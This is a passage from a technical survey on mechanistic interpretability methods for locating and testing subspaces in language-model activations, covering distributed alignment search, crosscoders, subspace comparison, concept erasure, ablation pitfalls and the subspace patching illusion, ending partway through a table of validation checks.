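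Clustering by co-activation instead groups latents that are active together more often than expected by chance. If two latents are each active on 1% of tokens and are independent, they will be active together on 0.01%. If they are active together on 0.5%, they probably belong together. This method assumes that the parts of one representation occur together, so it can separate alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday and merge different concepts that often appear in the same texts. Neither method checks whether the model uses the latents in a cluster as a unit.

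### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from the effects of interventions. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) first write a causal model, a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables that might describe what the network does. DAS then looks for a subspace that behaves like one of these variables when researchers copy the subspace's value from one input to another.

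Their introductory example is a small network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden neurons have the values h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the input p = 0, q = 1, copying p from an input where p and q are both 1 should change the output to "true". Copying the first neuron's value gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". Copying the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output changes to "true". The variable p therefore corresponds to a direction that involves both neurons.

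In general, if the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the candidate subspace, the intervention replaces the activation h with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h′ is the activation on the other input. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

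DAS assumes that the variables occupy perpendicular linear subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that DAS allows for a leftover subspace that has no effect on behaviour. The researcher has to supply the algorithm and the number of dimensions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of dimensions.

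DAS can help decide which algorithm a network uses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs were equal or both were unequal. DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that first works out whether each pair is equal, but stayed near chance (50%) for one that stores only the identity of the first object. Even a perfect score can be ambiguous, though. In a language model trained to judge entailment, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two, each representing the identity of one word.

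DAS also optimises the same accuracy that it reports, so a high score may partly reflect the search rather than the model. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A transformer's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so researchers should run the same search on an untrained model for comparison. Subspace swaps can mislead even without this problem, as the next section explains.

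Feucht and colleagues used DAS to test whether tasks share subspaces. They trained it separately on questions about months, weekdays, hours and addition, with subspaces of up to 8 or 16 dimensions. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could change the starting value or the amount added with more than 95% accuracy just before the MLP block of layer 18. Just after that block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the block had already combined the two inputs. The same pattern appeared in ordinary addition. They also succeeded in copying values between tasks, but they used the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, so this result shows that the information transfers, but not that the two subspaces are identical.

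### Partitioning the whole space

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), needs neither labels nor an algorithm. It rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks, so each coordinate belongs to exactly one subspace.

NDM assumes that features come in independent groups, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. The possible identities of the previous token are one such group. Suppose one group has three directions in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. In the horizontal plane, every activation lies on one of three lines, so it usually has close neighbours. In a plane made of one horizontal axis and the vertical axis, the two groups mix and the points scatter over the whole plane. NDM therefore chooses the rotation that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each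 subspace, summed over the subspaces. It sets the subspace sizes by starting with small, equal blocks and, during training, merging any two that still share a lot of information.

In an artificial test with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. To test it on GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five cases in which earlier research had established what information the model uses at a certain layer. They changed that information in the input, patched one subspace at a time, and measured how unevenly the effect was distributed across the subspaces. The score is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE latents, 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on principal components, and 0.21 for a random rotation. The NDM score comes from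 the settings that did best on these same tests, so it is probably somewhat too high.

NDM also found separate subspaces for two sources of knowledge in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each prompt began with a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace interfered with the answer the model learned in training but not with the answer given in the prompt. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace interfered only with the answer given in the prompt. If both answers depended on a shared subspace, patching it should interfere with both. However, NDM requires its subspaces to be orthogonal, so it may divide the space incorrectly if the subspaces the model uses overlap.

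### One dictionary for several layers or models

A subspace found at one layer may not exist in the same place at the next. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, address this by learning one dictionary for several layers. The encoder adds up contributions from the activation a_l at each layer l to produce a single code:

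f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,l a_l + b_enc)

A separate decoder then rebuilds each layer's activation from this code:

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

Each latent in a crosscoder has one value but a different decoder direction at each layer. Training minimises the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty, which weights each latent's value by the total length of its decoder directions. A feature counts as shared between layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. In an 18-layer model, most latents' directions changed substantially across layers, though much less than expected by chance. Removing a concept's layer 5 directions from the activations at layer 15 could therefore leave much of that concept in place.

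A latent with long decoder directions at many layers may still depend on only a few of them. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers, then zeroed one layer's activation at a time and measured how much each latent's value changed. They scored each latent from 1 (depends on a single layer) to 8 (depends equally on all eight). In Pythia-410M, the lengths of the decoder directions suggested a score above 7, but the measured score was about 2. Linking the layers' weights and randomly hiding layers during training roughly doubled the measured score.

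Crosscoders can also compare models that read the same text. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents appeared to be specific to each version, and most of the rest were shared. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that an L1 penalty can make shared concepts look specific to one model. If a concept is weaker in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent or with a separate latent for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, most latents that seemed specific to the chat version were such artefacts. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points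 out an opposite bias, in which a joint loss favours latents that help reconstruct both models.

The way a crosscoder selects its active latents can create agreement too. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters. If the active latents are selected jointly, their values will correlate partly because all four models use the same selection, so running each model alone is the fairer test. An earlier method called SPARC had the highest correlations under joint selection, but SharedSAE did best when each model was run alone. Its latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards.

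### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

A crosscoder represents persistent information once for all layers. The residualised SAEs of Poduval and colleagues, described earlier, subtract Ah + c, the linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier activation h, to keep this information out of the later dictionaries. This made the dictionaries less repetitive. When the researchers replaced the activations at several layers of Gemma 2 9B in sequence during a single run, the loss rose about half as much as with ordinary SAEs. But in Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing an unwanted attribute without damaging other information.

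With this design, if the later activation can be predicted linearly from the earlier one, the later SAE has nothing to learn about a subspace that persists across layers, even though the information is still there. To follow the subspace into the later layer, a researcher would have to multiply the first SAE's directions by the matrix A.

### Comparing two subspaces

Principal angles measure how similar two subspaces are by extending the idea of an angle between two lines to subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on.

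The cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces are the singular values of GᵀQ, where the columns of G are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace and the columns of Q are the same for the other. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) gives a short proof of this result, which dates back to Björck and Golub in 1973. For example, if one plane is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 1 and 0.6. The planes therefore share one direction, and their second principal angle is about 53 degrees. A common overlap score is the average squared cosine, here (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the subspaces differ in size, the average uses only as many angles as the smaller one has dimensions, so a line inside a 100-dimensional subspace scores 1.

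This score treats all directions equally, but the model may use some much more than others. Shared variance is the fraction of the activations' variance within one subspace that the other also captures. If the variance in the first plane is 9 along its first axis and 1 along its second axis, the second plane captures 9 + 0.36 = 9.36 out of 10. The shared variance is 94%, although the overlap score is 0.68.

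Principal angles require both subspaces to lie in the same space, so they can't compare two different models directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can, because it compares two sets of vectors recorded on the same inputs. If the rows of X and Y are the two sets, after subtracting each set's average, linear CKA is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. For one number per input, this is the squared correlation. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It can therefore be high when principal angles show no overlap at all. If two perpendicular directions in the stream always have the same value, the angle between them is 90 degrees and their CKA is 1. A researcher who wants to know whether an ablation of one subspace will also remove another needs principal angles, while CKA is better for asking whether two subspaces represent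 the same information.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A raw overlap score means little without a baseline. Suppose v is a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and none of the axes is special, so each has an expected value of 1/d. We can rotate the space so that any k-dimensional subspace lies along the first k axes. The expected squared length of the projection of v onto that subspace is therefore

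k × 1/d = k/d

A 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream captures an average of 2.4% of a random vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces also have an expected overlap score of 2.4%, but their closest pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.31, or an angle of about 72 degrees. Reporting only this smallest principal angle could therefore make unrelated subspaces look connected.

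*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured similar baselines in a stream of about 4,000 dimensions. Small random subspaces were almost orthogonal, with an average principal angle of 88.7 degrees. But CKA between activations in a subspace the researchers had found and in a random one was as high as 0.2, so a baseline of almost zero does not suit both measures.

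Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components accounted for 40–90% of the variance in residual streams with about 5,000 dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along component i, the expected squared cosine between two unrelated activations is roughly the sum of the pᵢ². With equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/4,096. Now suppose that 30 components share half of the variance equally and the other 4,066 share the rest. The sum becomes

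30 × (0.5/30)² + 4,066 × (0.5/4,066)² ≈ 0.0084

or about 1/119. Unrelated activations then overlap as if the stream had only 119 dimensions, which is 34 times the overlap one would expect from random vectors.

A similar effect applies to subspaces derived from activations, because SVD favours high-variance directions and SAEs need them to reconstruct well. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that lay almost entirely within the first principal components, so two collections of latents for unrelated concepts could overlap if each included such a latent. Random directions are therefore too weak a control for these subspaces. A better baseline is to run the same procedure on unrelated concepts, or on the same prompts with shuffled labels.

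### The span trap

Adding more latents to a subspace eventually makes it meaningless, because any d independent vectors span all of a d-dimensional space. The SAEs that Poduval and colleagues trained on Pythia-1.4B have 65,536 latents, while the model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. If 2,048 of the decoder directions are independent, they span the whole stream, so projecting an activation onto their span leaves it unchanged and ablating the span sets it to zero. Even 1,000 independent directions would capture, on average, 49% of a random vector's squared length, whatever the latents' labels.

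A large dictionary can define a set smaller than the whole space only if the number of latents active at once is limited. The three directions from the first section are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and unrestricted sums of them reach every point in that plane. If only one latent can be active, and its value can't be negative, the reachable points lie on three rays. These rays don't form a linear subspace, because adding a point on one ray to a point on another usually gives a point on none of them. If up to s latents can be active, as in the J-space, the reachable points form many overlapping pieces, each with at most s dimensions.

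No single matrix then projects every activation onto the set, so a method such as gradient pursuit has to search for the best latents for each one. The k/d baseline no longer applies, because the search can choose different latents for every vector. By a rough calculation, picking the 100 best-matching directions from 65,536 random ones captures about a third of a random vector in 2,048 dimensions, compared with 5% for a fixed 100-dimensional subspace. A sparse set that accounts for a third of an activation may therefore do no better than chance.

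## What does removing or swapping a subspace prove?

To test whether a model uses a subspace, researchers change the part of the activation that lies in it, leave the rest alone and let the later layers run. The result depends on the replacement value. The output can also change, or stay the same, for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works.

### The operations

Suppose the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Then UUᵀh is the projection of the activation h onto that subspace. The table shows the results of four operations on h = (5, 2). In this example, the subspace is the horizontal axis, the average activation μ is (4, 1), and another input gives the activation h′ = (3, 7).

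| Operation | New activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting out (zero ablation) | h − UUᵀh | (0, 2) |
| Mean ablation | h − UUᵀ(h − μ) | (4, 2) |
| Patching | h − UUᵀ(h − h′) | (3, 2) |
| Steering, with v = (1, 0) and α = 3 | h + αv | (8, 2) |

Resample ablation is patching with a randomly chosen input, so the subspace holds a realistic value unrelated to the current text.

Setting an SAE latent to zero while keeping the reconstruction error changes the activation h to h − fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If h is (5, 2), fᵢ is 4 and dᵢ is (1, 0), the result is (1, 2). The remaining 1 along dᵢ comes from other latents, the decoder bias or the error. Projecting out dᵢ would remove that too, leaving (0, 2), so zeroing tests a claim about the latent and projection tests a claim about its direction. In their study of dense latents, Sun and colleagues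 tested the direction by setting the residual stream's component along it to the value given by the decoder bias.

A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions, v₁ and v₂, which need not be perpendicular. If they are the columns of V, the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the two weights c = V⁺h whose combination Vc comes closest to h. The new activation is

h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. For v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.2, 1.6, 5), the weights are 1 and 2, and the swap gives (2.6, 0.8, 5). The third coordinate doesn't change because it is perpendicular to both directions. Dot products would have given 2.2 and 2.6 instead of 1 and 2, because each would include some of the other direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap between two J-lens vectors, each of which is a direction associated with one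 token in the vocabulary.

### Removing overlapping directions together

Overlap also causes trouble when a researcher removes directions one after another, because removing a later direction can reintroduce a component along an earlier one. Projecting (1, 0) out of the activation (0, 1) changes nothing, because the activation has no component along that direction. The activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 is 1/√2, so projecting out that direction next subtracts (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The activation now has a component of −0.5 along (1, 0), the direction removed first.

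Repeating both steps halves what is left each time, so the activation approaches zero but never reaches it. Subtracting both projections of the original activation at once doesn't work either. It turns (1, 0) into (−0.5, −0.5) because it subtracts the shared part twice.

The solution is to make the columns of U perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. Computing h − VV⁺h from the original directions gives the same result. Here the two directions span the whole plane, so the correct result is (0, 0). SAE decoder directions usually overlap, so removing a group of them requires one of these methods.

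### Concept erasure

Removing a chosen subspace can leave information about a concept elsewhere in the activation. Concept erasure methods use labelled examples of the concept to search for a change to the activation that makes the concept unreadable.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Each classifier's directions are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so later removals don't undo earlier ones. The paper tested INLP on vectors for words associated with men or with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

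*LEACE* (2023) introduces a one-step method of the same name. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output on the class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average output cannot lower the expected loss. So if every class has the same average activation, a predictor that ignores the activation does at least as well as any linear predictor that uses it.

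The LEACE formula is

h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this simplifies to

h − δ × δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, assuming that it has an inverse. LEACE moves each activation along δ, as an ordinary projection would, but it takes the spread of the data into account when deciding how far.

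Suppose the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the classes are equally common, and within each class the horizontal coordinate has a variance of 9 and the vertical one a variance of 1. Both projecting out δ and LEACE move the two class averages to zero, but projecting out δ turns the activation (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), while LEACE turns it into (2.7, −0.3). LEACE leaves most of the horizontal value in place because a value of 3 is mostly variation within a class. The simpler projection can still work well. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on class averages protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

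Classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose the component along some direction is always 0 for plural nouns, while for singular nouns it is 1 in three cases out of four and −3 in the fourth. Both averages are 0, but two ReLU neurons can compute the component's absolute value, which separates the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank one class above the other more often than not. In this example, a random singular noun has a higher component than a random plural noun 75% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be unreadable across a collection of biographies but still readable within the nurses' biographies.

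LEACE only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept, so a transformer's MLP blocks, which contain non-linear neurons, may still be able to use it. Some methods try to remove non-linear information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the representation, which suggests that erasing a concept more thoroughly also removes more of the other information. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could store the concept in encrypted form.

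### When a drop in performance misleads

*LEACE* tested whether erasure makes a model worse by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, at the input to every layer of several language models. It fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, because each erasure changes the activations that the next layer receives. The table gives the prediction loss after erasure, in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

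| Model | No change | Random subspaces | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces of the same size did almost no harm, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the damage. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. But after the LEACE erasure, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so some of the loss probably comes from more general disruption.

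The choice of method also affected where part of speech seemed to matter. *LEACE* compared the two methods one layer at a time in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect until layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11.

An intervention can disrupt the model generally by creating an activation unlike any the model normally produces. If a component is 8 for singular subjects and 10 for plural ones, zero is not a neutral value, because it lies 9 below their midpoint, or 4.5 times the difference between singular and plural. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as a dose on a similar scale and compares the doses from zero and mean ablation with the normal range.

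Mean ablation would give 9 here, a much more reasonable value, but an average can also be unnatural. For example, the average of the points on the weekday circle is its centre, where no weekday lies. Resample ablation avoids this problem within the subspace, but it can still combine values that never occur together, such as a singular subject in the subspace and a plural one in the rest of the activation.

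*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers treat the new activation like a normal one. But it can also activate circuits that normal inputs never use, and these may produce the behaviour the researcher expected. One way to keep edits realistic is to restrict each change to the surface on which natural activations approximately lie. *MANCE* (2026) does this for concept erasure and reports that it makes existing erasure methods more precise.

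Researchers can also compare an intervention with another that disturbs the model about as much. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model stores the confidence it later states. At layer 25, the patched activations at two neighbouring positions had almost the same cosine similarity to the unmodified ones, about 0.999. Patching recovered 24.3% of the original confidence at the first position and −1.4% at the second. The paper concludes that unnatural activations can't explain its results. The comparison is good evidence that the size of the disturbance isn't responsible, but two equally large disturbances can point in different directions, and the model may be more sensitive to one than to the other.

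Ablating a subspace can change the whole activation, because most layers normalise, or rescale, the stream before they read it. If the vector is (3, 4), dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher first projects out the second coordinate, the same step gives (1, 0), so the first coordinate is two-thirds larger even though the ablation didn't target it. Sun and colleagues found this effect in the pair of dense latents that helps regulate how widely Gemma 2 2B spreads its probability. Ablating the pair narrowed the spread, but much less when they held the scaling factor at its original value, so the pair seems to work largely through normalisation.

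### When no drop misleads

An ablation may also leave behaviour unchanged because another part of the model has the same information. Suppose the output depends on the larger of two coordinates, and both are 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. Setting only one coordinate to zero doesn't change the output, but setting both to zero produces the singular output for every subject.

A transformer can hold copies of the same information at different token positions. If a researcher projects out the subject's grammatical number at the verb's position after layer 10, an attention head in layer 12 may copy it again from the subject's position. This is a reason to erase a concept at every layer, as *LEACE* did, although doing so increases the risk of general damage to the model.

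Other components can also change their behaviour in response to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer while a model recalled facts, and another attention layer compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach models to compensate.

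The best-known backups are attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Given "After Mary and John met, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Heads called name movers copy that name to the final position, and when researchers remove them, backup heads take over part of the job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablations could identify eight known backups among the 141 heads other than the three main name movers. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so 0.50 is chance. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the three name movers were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

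Some of this apparent repair needs no new activity. Suppose head A adds 3 to a token's logit, and head B subtracts one-third of whatever A adds, for a total of 2. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. B has only stopped opposing A, though it appears to have made up for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition already exists in the unmodified model. On the name task, all seven heads that followed its proposed pattern were opposing heads of this kind. The paper also describes work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes part of self-repair to normalisation, which can enlarge the remaining components when one is removed.

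In all these cases, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a component normally contributes.

### The subspace patching illusion

Patching avoids some of these problems because the new value is also meaningful and should lead to a specific new answer. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can produce the expected answer even when the subspace doesn't carry the information being tested. For example, patching a subspace from a plural sentence into a singular one might make the model write "are" instead of "is", even though the subspace doesn't carry the subject's number.

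Their example is a tiny network whose input x we can take to be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is the third coordinate plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first direction, u, encodes whether the subject is singular or plural but has no effect on the output. Activation along the second direction, w, would affect the output but is always 0. The third direction also encodes the subject's number, and it determines the output.

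Now patch from a plural input, (1, 0, 1), into a singular one, (−1, 0, −1):

| Patched part | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third direction | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| u alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| w alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Both u and w | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Only the direction (u + w)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

In the last row, the two inputs have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along the patched direction. The patch therefore adds √2 times (u + w)/√2, which is u + w. This changes the component along u from −1 to 0 and the component along w from 0 to 1, and the answer flips. The inputs differ only along u, but the answer flips entirely because of the change along w. Makelov and colleagues call w dormant and u causally disconnected. Patching the whole plane containing u and w leaves the answer unchanged, because the component along w then takes its usual value of 0.

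Steering has a similar weakness. Adding w to the activation would change the answer, even though activations never vary along w on normal inputs. A successful steering experiment shows that later computation can respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. This leaves room for many directions like u. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction that represents which name comes first in the name task. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch without the direction's disconnected part. For the residual stream,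 they counted a part as disconnected if it couldn't directly affect the three name movers' queries.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
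| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first measure is the fall in the difference between the two names' logits, so a value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

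The test sentences used different names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since a patch can work just as well in a random MLP, its success is weak evidence of what the trained MLP has learned.

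Factual recall gave a similar result. In GPT-2 XL, patching single directions in MLP blocks made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block's activation barely changed the model's preference between the two cities.

This helps explain why ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing one MLP block's weights, often works even in blocks that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across the middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. A successful edit may therefore work through a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show that the block stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues recommend running searches such as DAS in the residual stream, because every update at a token position passes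 through it. They also recommend checking the result by other means.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and other members of the team behind DAS reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next step, so even a good description of a representation can include a disconnected part.

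They show this with the same tiny network. Its third direction, (0, 0, 1), carries the real signal. One component of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder changes the output by only 20% of the required amount, so the test would reject the real direction. The same calculation gives 40% for (u + w)/√2, so the supposed illusion scores higher than the real signal. Rescaling both remainders to length 1 doesn't help, because they become the same vector, and patching along it changes the output by the full required amount.

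The test fails here because the output weights read only one direction. In GPT-2, the MLP's output weights read 768 directions, so the example doesn't overturn the results in the table, but it does show that a large disconnected part alone doesn't prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden coordinates can make (u + w)/√2 play the role of the real signal. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a transformer, where attention heads and MLP blocks do different work.

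The two groups also disagree about what counts as a successful patch. Wu and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy, on which their own DAS direction scored about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They therefore see the MLP result as a failed search rather than a misleading success. They argue that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves although nothing important has changed. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the model's preference is significant, and three such components would change the answer.

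For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a search can succeed with any direction that produces the second answer. A direction trained on many facts and tested on others would be better evidence that the model has a general variable for location.

Both groups nevertheless found a direction in the residual stream that passes their tests. Wu and colleagues also traced where theirs comes from. Accuracy was about 11% in the stream before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and 69% in the stream after the layer. No single head in the block scored above 0%, but leaving out either of two heads reduced the combined score more than leaving out any other. Patching the heads one at a time would have missed a variable that they represent together.

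### Maps that can find any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable in a linear subspace, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, doesn't require this. Under that theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. A researcher could therefore apply an invertible non-linear function to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse. This might find variables that DAS misses.

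Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function, called an alignment map, is unrestricted, any network can match any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

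The proof uses the fact that a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable from it and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can output an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's answers then match the algorithm's perfectly, but the map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

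Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the name task, an eight-layer map reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the language model Pythia-410M at every stage of training, even at the start, when the model's weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, non-linear maps scored over 80% even on random networks.

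The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map performed poorly. The scores of linear maps tracked the model's improvement during training more closely than those of non-linear maps, which suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even a linear search may contribute part of the solution.

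Restricting the search to linear subspaces therefore assumes that models store information linearly, and a successful search can't fully justify that assumption. There is some support for it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use such representations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

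## What must be shown before a subspace is called a functional component?

Removing or swapping a subspace can change a model's answers because the edit was large, because the search found a subspace that worked by chance, or because a patch activated a dormant direction. Before calling the subspace a functional component, researchers need to rule out these explanations and show what the subspace does. The table lists seven checks.

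| Check | Error it guards against | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| A definition that others can compute | The subspace depends on unstated choices | Another group follows the recipe and gets something different |
| Stability over seeds, data, estimators and models | The subspace reflects one sample or one setting | Repeated searches agree no more than chance |
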